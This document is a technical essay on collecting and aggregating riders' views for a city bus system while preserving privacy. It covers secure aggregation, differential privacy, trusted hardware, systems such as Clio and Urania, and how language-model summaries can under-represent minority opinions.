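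Balanced sampling gives a group of ten users as much influence on the model as a group of thirty. This is harmless if each user ends up with a personal model, but if the centre used the balanced model to choose a shared timetable, it would give small groups extra weight without having decided to. Without balancing, the model leans towards the majority, even if the majority hardly cares about the outcome.

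The shared model would be more useful inside the local agents. Each agent could adapt a copy to its own rider and keep it on the phone. The centre would then send out several candidate timetables, the agents would score them, and the aggregators would add up the scores. Srewa and colleagues tested this arrangement with each scorer representing a country instead of a person.

Adding up separate scores can in principle avoid the loss that comes from pooling everyone's choices, but a reward model's scores don't measure how much people care. In the FedGD experiment, the gap between two answers that the model had ranked correctly averaged 2.4 points with federated averaging and 23 points with separate models, although the simulated users were the same. A centre that added up raw scores would give some riders ten times the influence of others because of how their agents had been trained. Putting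 every agent's scores on the same scale, for example from 0 to 1, would prevent that, but it would treat every rider as having the same amount at stake. Federated training also leaves the city to choose between the highest average and the best result for the worst-off riders.

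## How can the centre learn the total without seeing any one person's report?

If each rider's agent scores the candidate timetables, the centre can choose one from the total scores alone. But a server normally has to receive the separate scores before it can add them up, and those scores can hint at whether a rider is a night worker or a student. Cryptography lets the server add up scores it can't read. But even an exact total can reveal something about one person, so working systems also add random noise. The noise reduces accuracy only slightly for a whole city but a great deal for a small group.

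### Three promises about personal data

Technology companies make three promises about personal data that sound alike but ask people to trust different things.

The original promise of federated learning was that data would stay on the device, but the nurse also has to trust that what her phone sends reveals little about that data.

Google's newer systems are designed to encrypt data before it leaves the device and to let only approved code read it. The nurse has to trust that code and the hardware that runs it.

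Other providers hold the data themselves and promise that their staff see only summaries, as Anthropic does with Clio, its tool for analysing conversations with its chatbot. This requires the most trust, because the provider could later use the data for something else.

Keeping data on the phone isn't always the safest choice. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google changed the training of its Gboard keyboard models. Phones used to send model updates, and now they upload encrypted training data. More personal data leave the phone, but the mathematical privacy guarantee is stronger, and outsiders can now inspect the server's code, which they couldn't before.

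### What updates and totals can reveal

A model update usually blends the effects of many examples. But if only one example affects some part of the model, the change to that part can amount to a copy of the example.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128, and every row in a 64-row batch of tabular data, just by observing honest training. The method works only if the model's first layer has a particular, common form and the update comes from a single training step. Federated averaging usually takes many steps per round, which probably makes recovery harder.

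Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They studied attacks that start with a guess at the data and adjust it until it would produce the same update. With modern image models and a server that follows the rules, they found reconstruction improbable even when the update came from a single image. However, they didn't consider attacks like Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's, and they leave open whether their conclusion holds for other kinds of data. A rider's record is mostly a table of times and stops, so the evidence about images is not very reassuring. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), the older worry that updates can reveal what people type remains.

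The uncertainty has practical consequences. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The privacy regulator concluded that the model's weights might reveal sensitive information, and the project did not continue. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided each project assesses its own risks.

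An exact total can reveal one person's report through subtraction. Suppose a district reports 12 night workers on Monday and 13 on Tuesday. Anyone who knows that a nurse was the only person to join in between can infer that she works nights. Someone who controls all the other reports can subtract them from the total at any time to learn hers.

Other exact statistics also have this weakness. If an attacker surrounds the nurse's report with 50 invented low reports and 50 invented high ones, the median is her report. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, give a similar example to explain why their system adds noise even to the statistics it uses to choose its own settings.

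### Adding masks that cancel out

Suppose three agents have the reports 4, 7 and 1, and the server should learn only the total, 12. Each pair of agents first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. The first and second agents share the mask 5, the first and third share 9, and the second and third share 2. In each pair, one agent adds the mask to its report and the other subtracts it.

| Agent | Report | Masks | What the server sees |
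|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | +5, +9 | 18 |
| Second | 7 | −5, +2 | 4 |
| Third | 1 | −9, −2 | −10 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server adds up 18, 4 and −10 and gets 12, the true total, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. In a real system the masks come from an enormous range, and the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so each masked report looks random. This method, called secure aggregation, works for anything the centre can add up. An agent that sends a histogram, a model update or its part of a regression matrix masks each number in it separately.

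Masking also works when reports pass through layers of aggregators. *DisAgg* (2026) describes relays that add up masked reports and pass partial sums to the server. If the first two agents in the example belong to one district and the third to another, the districts forward 22 and −10. Those sums add up to 12 without revealing the true district totals, 11 and 1. But the centre sometimes needs a separate total for each district or bus route, for example to judge how reliable a trial was. Agents would then have to share masks only within their own group, and each group would have to be large enough to hide its members.

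Phones often lose their connection halfway through. If the third agent never reports, the server gets 18 + 4 = 22, although the other two agents' unmasked reports add up to 11. The extra 11 comes from the masks 9 and 2, which no longer cancel. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) explains the usual remedy. Before reporting, each agent splits the information needed to rebuild its masks into pieces and gives them to other agents. If an agent drops out, the server collects enough of its pieces from the others to work out the missing masks.

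This creates a new risk if the third agent was only late, because the server could then add 11 to its −10 and read the report. Each agent therefore also adds a private mask, which it shares with no other agent, and splits that mask into pieces too. The others help the server remove only the private mask if an agent reported, and only the shared masks if it dropped out. A late report stays hidden as long as enough of them refuse to reveal both kinds of mask for the same agent.

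No method of hiding the reports can protect against collusion. If the first two agents tell the server that they reported 4 and 7, it can subtract these from the total of 12 and learn that the third reported 1. A dishonest server could also invent agents, whose reports it would already know. Secure aggregation therefore protects the nurse only if enough of the other participants are real people who keep their reports to themselves.

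The method also demands a lot of work from phones. In the protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, each phone's work grows in proportion to the number of participants, and 10,000 phones form about 50 million pairs. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, by Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, describes a protocol in which each phone shares masks with only some of the others, so its work grows far more slowly. But phones still have to wait for one another. If ten phones a second become available, gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and by then some of the early ones may no longer be available.

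### What differential privacy guarantees

Noise is the standard protection against subtraction. If the published number of night workers could easily be off by one or two, a change from 12 to 13 no longer reveals whether the nurse is among them. Differential privacy makes this idea exact. Let $M$ be the procedure that turns everyone's reports into a published result. It is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

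$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for any two sets of reports $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's report, and any set $S$ of possible results. In other words, changing the nurse's report can't make any result much more or less likely. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the main limit fails.

A value of $\varepsilon$ is easier to judge by what it could let someone learn. Suppose the nurse's employer thinks there is a 50% chance that she complained about the timetable. If $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the published result can raise that to at most 73%, even if the employer knows every other report. With an $\varepsilon$ of 10, the limit is 99.995%, which gives her almost no protection.

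The guarantee covers only what the nurse's own report adds. If the totals show that nearly all night workers dislike the timetable, her employer can guess that she does too, whether or not she took part.

Noise also requires a cap on each report. If riders answer yes or no, one person can change the count by at most 1, and a small amount of noise hides that. If they report utilities from 0 to 100, hiding one person's report takes 100 times as much noise. Cheu and colleagues note that a cap set too low distorts the total, while one set too high adds unnecessary noise. In the bus city, then, nobody's need can count for more than a fixed maximum, however desperate it is. Putting everyone's utilities on the same scale was a political choice in earlier parts of the design, but adding noise makes some limit of this kind technically necessary.

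### Noise from the centre or from each agent

A trusted centre could sum the true reports and add noise once, to the total. For a yes-or-no question with $\varepsilon = 1$, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, or about 1.4 people.

If nobody trusts the centre, each agent can randomise its own answer before sending it. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it tells the truth with probability $e/(1+e)$, about 73%, and gives the opposite answer otherwise. The centre can't believe any single answer, but it knows how often agents lie and can correct for it. If $s$ is the share of agents that answered yes, its estimate of the true share is

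$$\frac{s - 0.269}{0.462}$$

For example, if 60% of riders want an earlier bus, about 54.6% of the answers will be yes, and the formula turns this back into 60%. The correction also magnifies the randomness in the answers. The table shows the standard deviation of the noise in the estimated share.

| Size of group | Noise added once by the centre | Noise added by each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.0096 |
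| 100 | 0.014 | 0.096 |

In a group of 10,000, the noise shifts the count by about 96 people if every agent adds its own, compared with 1.4 if a trusted party adds it. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) state in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* that, in general, the error in a total grows with the number of contributors when agents add the noise themselves, but not when a trusted party does.

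An error of one percentage point hardly matters when 10,000 riders choose between two timetables. But suppose 60 of 100 night workers want an earlier bus. If a trusted centre adds the noise, its estimate will usually fall between 57% and 63%. If each agent adds its own noise, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 41% to 79%, so the centre couldn't tell whether most of the workers want the bus. With each agent adding noise, it would take about 4,600 people to match the precision a trusted centre gets from 100.

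Google had this problem when looking for words missing from its keyboard's dictionaries. Van Overveldt and Ramage report that the older method, in which phones added the noise, often found no new words in languages with few users. It also gave a weak privacy guarantee, with an $\varepsilon$ of 10 per device per day against a server that looked at individual uploads. The newer method adds the noise centrally, inside protected hardware, and has an $\varepsilon$ of ln 3 (about 1.1) per device per week.

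Some small groups never appear in the results. If a program doesn't know the categories in advance, it leaves out any with a low count, because the appearance of a rare category could reveal that a particular person took part. Tandon, in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, gives the example of a recording about an encounter with aliens, which the system counts but never reports. In the bus city, the same rule could leave out the one rider who needs a wheelchair ramp at a certain stop. The city could list ramps as a category beforehand, but noise would still obscure a single request.

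Secure aggregation can provide nearly the accuracy of central noise without a trusted centre. Each agent adds a little noise to its report before masking it, and together these additions equal the noise a trusted centre would have added. Because the server never sees any report alone, each agent's noise can be small. With 10,000 agents and $\varepsilon = 1$, it needs a standard deviation of only about 0.014. Agents that secretly leave out their share of the noise weaken the protection for everyone. Bell-Clark and colleagues note that this approach matches central noise for sums but not for some harder problems.

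### Each question uses up privacy

If the city asks the same question every week and adds fresh noise each time, it can remove most of the noise by averaging the answers. Designers therefore set a privacy budget, a limit on the total $\varepsilon$ across all questions. In the simplest accounting, the values add up, so ten questions with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 each use 10.

If the city wants a total of 1 for a whole year of weekly questions, each question gets 1/52, and central noise rises from 1.4 people to about 74. That is still less than one percentage point for a group of 10,000, but it makes the result for 100 night workers meaningless. If each agent adds its own noise, even the result for 10,000 people has a standard deviation of about 52 percentage points. More careful accounting that allows a small $\delta$ can reduce the noise but doesn't remove the problem.

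A guarantee therefore means little unless we know what period it covers. For a device that contributes every week, a weekly $\varepsilon$ of ln 3 (about 1.1) can reach a total of about 57 in a year if the weekly values are simply added. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines for evaluating such claims, because the lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well.

A limited privacy budget also restricts price rounds and bandit algorithms, because they need many replies from each agent and each reply uses some of the budget. The city has to choose between a few precise questions and many vague ones. To hear from night workers at all, it may do best to ask them something specific a few times a year.

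### Google's system of October 2025

Adding noise at the centre requires somebody to handle the true reports. In the system that Cheu and colleagues describe, Google used a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that runs approved code on data that even the machine's operator can't read.

1. A phone decides what to upload and obtains an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in trusted hardware. It checks that a public log lists both the service's software and the access policy for the data.
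2. The phone encrypts the data and uploads them with that policy, which states which programs may process the data, how much noise they must add, and how many times they may use each upload.
3. The key service gives decryption keys only to programs that match the policy and run in trusted hardware.
4. A language model reads each upload separately and answers a question about it, such as its topic. The program then clears the model's memory before the next upload.
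5. Another program limits how much each upload can contribute, adds up the answers and adds noise. Only the noisy totals leave the protected hardware.

The key service also tracks how much of the privacy budget remains. An operator who restarted the service to erase that record would also destroy the keys to the data.

Google uses this system in Recorder, an app for Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech. The developers wanted to know what people were recording, such as business meetings or reminders. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, explain that phones upload some transcripts from users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, sorts the transcripts by topic, and the developers receive noisy totals with an $\varepsilon$ of 1. Tandon says that a single run processes up to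 about 100,000 inputs, and that speed and memory limits make it difficult to use models with more than 20 billion parameters.

A city could upload riders' messages about the buses and have a model count the reasons for their complaints. This resembles what a local agent does when it turns a complaint into a report, except that the model reads the messages on a server.

Lagzdin and Ramage describe the published guarantee as protecting each user, but Cheu and colleagues specify that it protects each upload, which is weaker. If the nurse uploads ten recordings, her total $\varepsilon$ could be as high as 10. Google planned to let the system group uploads by person, using an identifier that would stay encrypted outside the trusted hardware. Until the system can do this, an organisation that wants to protect each person has to control how often each phone uploads.

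Riders also couldn't verify what the model does with their words. The access policy doesn't specify the question put to the model, because the noise protects people whatever the question is. Leaving it out is reasonable for privacy but less so for representing riders' views. If the model mistook complaints about missed connections for complaints about crowding, the noisy totals would look normal, and nobody could read the messages to find the mistake.

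### What the hardware lets slip

Trusted hardware hides the data, but an outsider may still observe how long a message is, how much memory a program uses or when it sends its results. These side channels can reveal something about the data. For example, an encrypted list of totals may get longer when somebody's upload introduces a new category.

Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), in *SNPeek*, found a leak of this kind in software for privately counting common items, an application that Google has deployed. Chip makers exclude several such channels from their guarantees, so application developers have to deal with them. Bell-Clark and colleagues (2026) listed six side channels in Google's own platform that an insider might exploit. Google has since begun hiding message lengths with random padding, and the researchers proposed a way to disguise memory use. They describe the other four, including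 message timing, as open research.

The guarantees for AMD's SEV-SNP, one of the technologies Google uses, also exclude physical attacks by someone with access to the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes the trade-off as exchanging trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one", the chip maker.

Even so, the practical gains can be large. When Google trained a Japanese keyboard model the old way, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed in 38 days, because many never received a task or couldn't finish it. With encrypted uploads, the server collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it. It could also spread each phone's contributions evenly across training, which reduced the noise needed for a given privacy guarantee.

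In a live test of an English model with 3.5 million phones in each group, Daly and colleagues found that typing speed and correction rate stayed about the same, and the model used a third of the privacy budget. Training took three weeks instead of two months. So far they have used the system only for models with up to 10 million parameters.

### One message from each phone

In May 2026, Google announced a system that protects data with cryptography as well as hardware. Gascón and Raykova argue that researchers will keep finding side channels, so the data should stay protected even when the hardware fails. The cryptography they describe matches Willow, a protocol they developed with colleagues. Willow avoids the long exchanges between phones that secure aggregation used to require.

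The main idea is to add up the encrypted reports and their keys separately. In a toy version, each agent encrypts its report by adding a secret key to it. For example, agents with reports 4, 7 and 1 might choose the keys 20, 35 and 50.

1. The agents send the server their encrypted reports: 24, 42 and 51.
2. In the same message, each agent sends its key, encrypted a second time so that the server can't read it.
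3. The server adds up the encrypted reports and gets 117. It also adds up the encrypted keys without decrypting them, which this kind of encryption allows.
4. A small committee of other devices helps the server decrypt only the sum of the keys, 105.
5. The server subtracts 105 from 117 and gets 12.

The real protocol uses a more elaborate form of encryption, but the steps are similar. An agent can send one message and disconnect, because it doesn't need a list of the other participants and no masks have to cancel. A phone that never reports doesn't disrupt the calculation, because neither its report nor its key is in the sums.

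The messages are reasonably small. Bell-Clark and colleagues report that each phone uploads less than 500 kilobytes for a list of 100,000 numbers, and a regression matrix with 100 columns would need far less. The committee's work doesn't grow with the length of the lists, since its members handle only keys. *DisAgg* points out that the committee still needs several rounds of communication, so some waiting remains, but only for a few devices instead of everyone.

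The committee is also the main thing people have to trust. Most of its members must be honest, because a corrupt majority could help the server decrypt a single person's key. Willow doesn't specify how to choose members, and a provider that filled the committee with its own devices would defeat the protection. Gascón and Raykova say phones take turns to serve, but they don't give the size of the committees.

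A dishonest server might also ask an honest committee to decrypt a "sum" that contains only the nurse's key. One version of Willow therefore has verifiers check that the sum includes many different contributions, each only once. Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WillowFold*, found a gap in Willow's security proof and showed how to close it. They also greatly reduced the computation needed for the check, so that it takes less than a second for eight million phones.

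A server could still invent phones and subtract their reports from the total, so Google's system adds noise before releasing it. Gascón and Raykova don't state an $\varepsilon$, so readers can't judge how strong that protection is. Hidden reports are also harder to check for impossible values. Willow doesn't address that problem, but *OPA* (2024), a competing one-message protocol, includes such checks.

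Trusted hardware remains as a second layer, proving to outsiders that the server is running the published code. Individual reports stay encrypted even inside that hardware, so a side-channel attack on it should reveal much less. To get the nurse's report, an attacker would have to break the cryptography or corrupt the committee.

This protection limits the server to adding up the uploads. It can't have a language model read each one, as the Recorder system does, so the phone has to turn its information into numbers first. That suits an architecture with local agents, since this is their job, although a phone can't run as large a model as a server can. But a sum can't include the nurse's explanation that her ward hands over late on Fridays, unless somebody thought of that reason beforehand and told the agents to count it.

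## What do summaries in ordinary language reveal and leave out?

A summary in ordinary language can include details that nobody asked the agents to measure. The nurse's agent might write that she needs a later bus only on Fridays, when her ward hands over late, and that a shared taxi, which isn't among the city's timetable options, would do just as well. From ratings alone, the city would learn that she wants a later bus but not when or why, and it might delay the bus every day.

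A missing option can do more harm than a miscounted vote. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Britain's 2016 referendum, in which people could vote only for the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, even if more of them would have supported something in between.

Text is harder to combine than numbers. An aggregator can add two totals, but to merge two paragraphs it has to decide what to leave out, and each further layer of aggregation can leave out more.

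Text is also harder to check. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) invented a short debate about spending money on doughnuts and scored summaries of it with a common measure of similarity in meaning. A summary that swapped the views of a supporter and an opponent scored higher (0.72) than a correct paraphrase (0.62).

Summaries in ordinary language are also harder to keep private. A program can protect a number by capping it and adding noise, but there is no obvious way to do this to a sentence. If a nurse's summary gives her ward's late Friday handover as a reason, and only one ward in the city hands over late on Fridays, the summary reveals where she works.

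### How Clio summarises conversations

The first widely known system for summarising private text on a large scale was Clio, which analyses conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's main steps.

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done. Software records simpler features, such as the number of messages.
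2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar lists, and sorts the conversations into clusters.
3. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.

Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49, and nobody has to choose the topics in advance. Clio showed, for example, that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about care for elderly people. In the bus city, the same method might reveal that hundreds of riders complain about the same ticket machine, even if no official had thought to ask about it.

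The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats they had generated on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can sort text by topic, but a city also needs to know what people want. A cluster called "complaints about the last bus" could include both riders who want it earlier and riders who want it later.

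Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model that reads each conversation has instructions to leave out private details, and so does the model that describes the clusters. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes any description that still seems to contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final clusters.

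These safeguards protect users from the people who read the summaries, but Anthropic already holds the conversations. When its staff use Clio to look for abuse, they leave out the minimum cluster size and the final check, and a small authorised group can trace results back to accounts. A city that copied the system could trace complaints back to individual riders in the same way.

The minimum cluster size also limits what the city could discover. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find rare patterns. The nurse's idea of a shared taxi would disappear unless many other riders had suggested it too.

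Clio has become a regular research tool. One study, cited in *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), used it on more than four million conversations to see which kinds of work people do with Claude. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz report that Anthropic has renamed it Anthropic Insights and in August 2026 presented a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with it. An outside audit for the pilot couldn't identify any users. But in tests on their own copy of Clio, Annamalai and colleagues recovered medical details from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted, and argue that such systems need formal privacy guarantees.

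### What leaks when summaries quote people

A summary exposes someone most directly by quoting them. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this with 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics. About 60% of the conversations contained planted strings, such as made-up email addresses and phone numbers. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by quoting examples. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had descriptions that exposed at least one.

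Mehta then withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an email address, a phone number, a postcode or a planted string. This removed all the measured leaks, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The 22 missing clusters contained only about 7% of the planted strings, so they were probably very small. A minimum cluster size may therefore remove many topics from the published results while excluding few conversations.

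The test doesn't show how often real systems leak. Mehta chose a method that quotes people, whereas Clio instructs its models to leave out private details. The test also counted only exact matches, so it would have missed a description such as "a nurse on the only ward that hands over late on Fridays". And the deletion step searched for the same kinds of strings Mehta had planted, so its perfect score is not very surprising.

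### Writing from noisy keywords

Urania, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google, uses the formal guarantee of differential privacy in place of instructions to omit private details. The model that writes the final summaries has no access to the conversations.

1. Software clusters the conversations with added noise, so that no single conversation can noticeably move the centre of a cluster.
2. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters that appear too small.
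3. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.
4. A model writes a description of the cluster from those keywords alone.

Anything a program computes from noisy results is at least as private as the results themselves. The last model therefore can't weaken the privacy guarantee, even if it follows its instructions badly.

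But keywords don't show how facts are connected, and a reason depends on that connection. Given "Friday", "ward", "handover" and "late bus", a model might correctly guess that a late handover makes staff miss their bus, or wrongly guess that late buses delay the handover. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) includes a similar keyword method for comparison, and its prompt tells the model not to invent examples or details.

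Liu and colleagues used public chatbot conversations to compare Urania with a simplified version of Clio that had no formal privacy protection. The table shows how many of the simplified Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries.

| Total $\varepsilon$ | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Without noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics, so most of the loss comes from the noise rather than the keywords. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strongest. Even the strongest setting gives a rather weak guarantee. With an $\varepsilon$ of 5, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular conversation is in the data could in principle become 99.3% sure. The guarantee also covers each conversation rather than each person, much like the one for Google's Recorder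 app.

When $\varepsilon$ fell from 17 to 14, the number of clusters dropped by 11% but topic coverage dropped by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering excludes certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. A city summarising complaints this way wouldn't know which ones had disappeared either.

Other results look better for Urania. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) reports that language models used as judges chose its summaries over the unprotected ones up to 70% of the time, perhaps because they were more concise. But when a model scored the summaries separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so the preference may not mean much. Knop and Liu also describe an attempt to detect whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, it scored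 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the unprotected version. The difference is small, so the mathematical guarantee is a better reason to trust Urania than this test.

Larger datasets make noise less of a problem. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They published statistics on about 800 clusters with a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.04, so the statistics can raise a 50% suspicion to at most 51%. They also dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations.

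However, this study was partly a search for things the researchers already knew about. Among recreational uses, they kept only clusters that matched trends they had found in the press, in blog posts or on social media. *SHIP* (2026) considers five methods that offer a formal guarantee. In one, a model draws up the categories without seeing any of the data. That is safe, but the city would be unlikely to learn of a problem that neither its officials nor the model had thought of.

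### Whose opinions go missing

A summary can protect everyone's privacy and still represent some people badly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether this happens to people with minority views. Researchers asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and 1,000 about how AI was changing their lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Language models then summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question.

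A smaller model, trained on people's ratings of such summaries, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary reflected each opinion. Every language model's summaries reflected the opinions of self-described minority members less well than everyone else's. The gap was as much as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and the average gaps for these were 0.03 and 0.04. When they picked groups at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

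A gap of 0.08 is substantial, since the best and worst of the 18 models in the main benchmark differed by only 0.07 in overall score. But the scoring model's scores correlated only moderately with people's judgments (about 0.48). Even a fair summary would probably show some gap, because it would give a rare opinion less space than a common one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that summaries reflect minority views less well, but it doesn't show that those views got less than their fair share.

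The two methods of finding minorities also picked out mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. Some participants who felt alone in their views held fairly common ones, while others made unusual arguments without realising they were unusual. One, for example, welcomed tariffs for starting conversations about race. A local agent therefore can't find out whether a person's view is rare just by asking that person.

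The order in which a model reads people's opinions can also affect how well its summary represents them. Cunningham and colleagues had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and software compared the result with the original speech. Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, gave more weight to the end of the debate and often left out speakers in the middle completely. GPT-5 showed little bias of this kind.

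The summaries also tended to be worse for speakers of less widely used languages, even when the models worked from official English translations, perhaps because the translations had already lost information. The summaries were better for left-of-centre parties than for others, mainly because they left out less of what those parties' members said.

People also leave views out when they write summaries. Gudiño-Rosero simulated discussions among the lawmakers of six Swiss parties about 12 proposals that went to a popular vote. Short statements by a language model generally covered more of the views within a party than the party's own press release did. But the lawmakers were simulated, and parties usually write press releases to look united.

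### Separating the counting from the writing

Cunningham and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, telling their models to give all speakers equal attention, but it had no significant effect on the bias towards certain positions in the debate.

Splitting up the task worked better. In the study's most successful method, a model first summarised each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals. It then summarised each heading across all the speakers, and finally combined these summaries into one. By the study's regression estimates, when Claude Sonnet 4 summarised everything at once, speakers at the start of a debate scored about 0.46 and those in the middle about 0.17. With the layered method, the scores were about 0.38 and 0.26, so the gap narrowed partly because the first speakers scored lower. Differences between languages and parties remained.

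This suits an architecture with local agents, because each agent would summarise its own person's views anyway. But the headings may be essential. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research in which summarising in layers improved summaries of scientific papers, which have a standard structure, but worsened summaries of other texts.

Another remedy is to use ordinary software to work out the group's overall view and a language model only to put that view into words. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tried this on film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. A model first recorded whether each critic liked the plot, the acting and other aspects of a film. Software then searched for the overall verdict that disagreed least with the critics, and a model wrote it up. Strong models such as GPT-5 handled disagreement reasonably well without the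 software, but some others did much worse. With it, all the models produced good results.

The rule for combining opinions still matters. If the software chooses the verdict that minimises total disagreement, it sides with the majority on every aspect. Suppose 60 riders want the last bus early and 40 want it late. The software would report that riders want it early, and a well-written summary would hide the other 40. Giving the model both counts and requiring it to include them would be safer.

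### Statements with a proportional guarantee

Fish and colleagues take a more ambitious approach, called generative social choice. They want to choose a short list of statements, from all those anybody could write, that represents people in proportion to their numbers. A language model predicts how highly each person would rate a statement and writes new statements for groups of people.

1. Find a statement that some group of $n/k$ people would all rate highly. The best one is the statement whose lowest rating within its group is as high as possible.
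2. Add the statement to the list, assign that group to it and set those people aside.
3. Repeat with everyone else until the list has $k$ statements.

With 100 riders and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. If there is a possible statement that 20 night workers would all rate at least 5 out of 6, the process guarantees that at least one of them gets a statement they rate at 5 or more. In the first round that sets aside a night worker, all 20 are still available, so the process could choose that statement. It must therefore choose one that everyone in its group rates at 5 or more, including that night worker.

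This guarantee is modest, because it ensures a good statement for only one of the 20. A group of 15 is not guaranteed one. The guarantee also assumes that the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement.

Fish and colleagues tested these assumptions in a survey of 100 Americans about abortion. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6, but they ordered pairs of different ratings correctly 86.7% of the time. The model was bad at finding groups of people who might agree, so the researchers used clustering software for that. They then matched the five resulting statements to a new sample of 100 people, 84 of whom said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

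Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, improve the method by limiting the number of words instead of the number of statements. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would be misleading, so their rule gives the larger group nine tenths of the words. They also prove that if predicted ratings can be wrong by one point in either direction, the guarantee weakens by two points, and that no other method relying on such predictions can have a stronger guarantee.

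They tried their system, PROSE, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. The table shows how often a test statement revealed a violation of proportionality, meaning that a large enough group would have been better served by that statement.

| Method | Birth control, evenly spread ratings | Birth control, uneven ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
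|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 19% | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| Clustering, then one statement per cluster | 30% | 23% | 17% | 37% |
| One prompt with everyone's text | 65% | 36% | 39% | 13% |
| One prompt without anyone's text | 68% | 41% | 19% | 32% |

PROSE did best every time. For the obesity drug, GPT-4o wrote a more proportional list of statements when it hadn't seen the reviews than when it had seen all 80, so a plausible summary doesn't prove that a model used what people told it. But GPT-4o also supplied the ratings in this test, and nobody asked the reviewers what they thought of the statements.

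The predictions are the weakest part of the method. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that models poorly predict what people will think of new statements, especially on contested topics. The predictions in Fish and colleagues' survey on abortion were fairly good even though the topic is contested, but participants had written about their views at length and rated several example statements. Predictions from a few messages about buses would probably be worse. In simulations, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) found that model-written statements were much worse compromises when the model wasn't properly tuned to the population.

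The city could rely less on these predictions by using the statements only to find options. If one statement proposed shared taxis on Fridays, the centre could add that to the plans it sends out for local agents to score.

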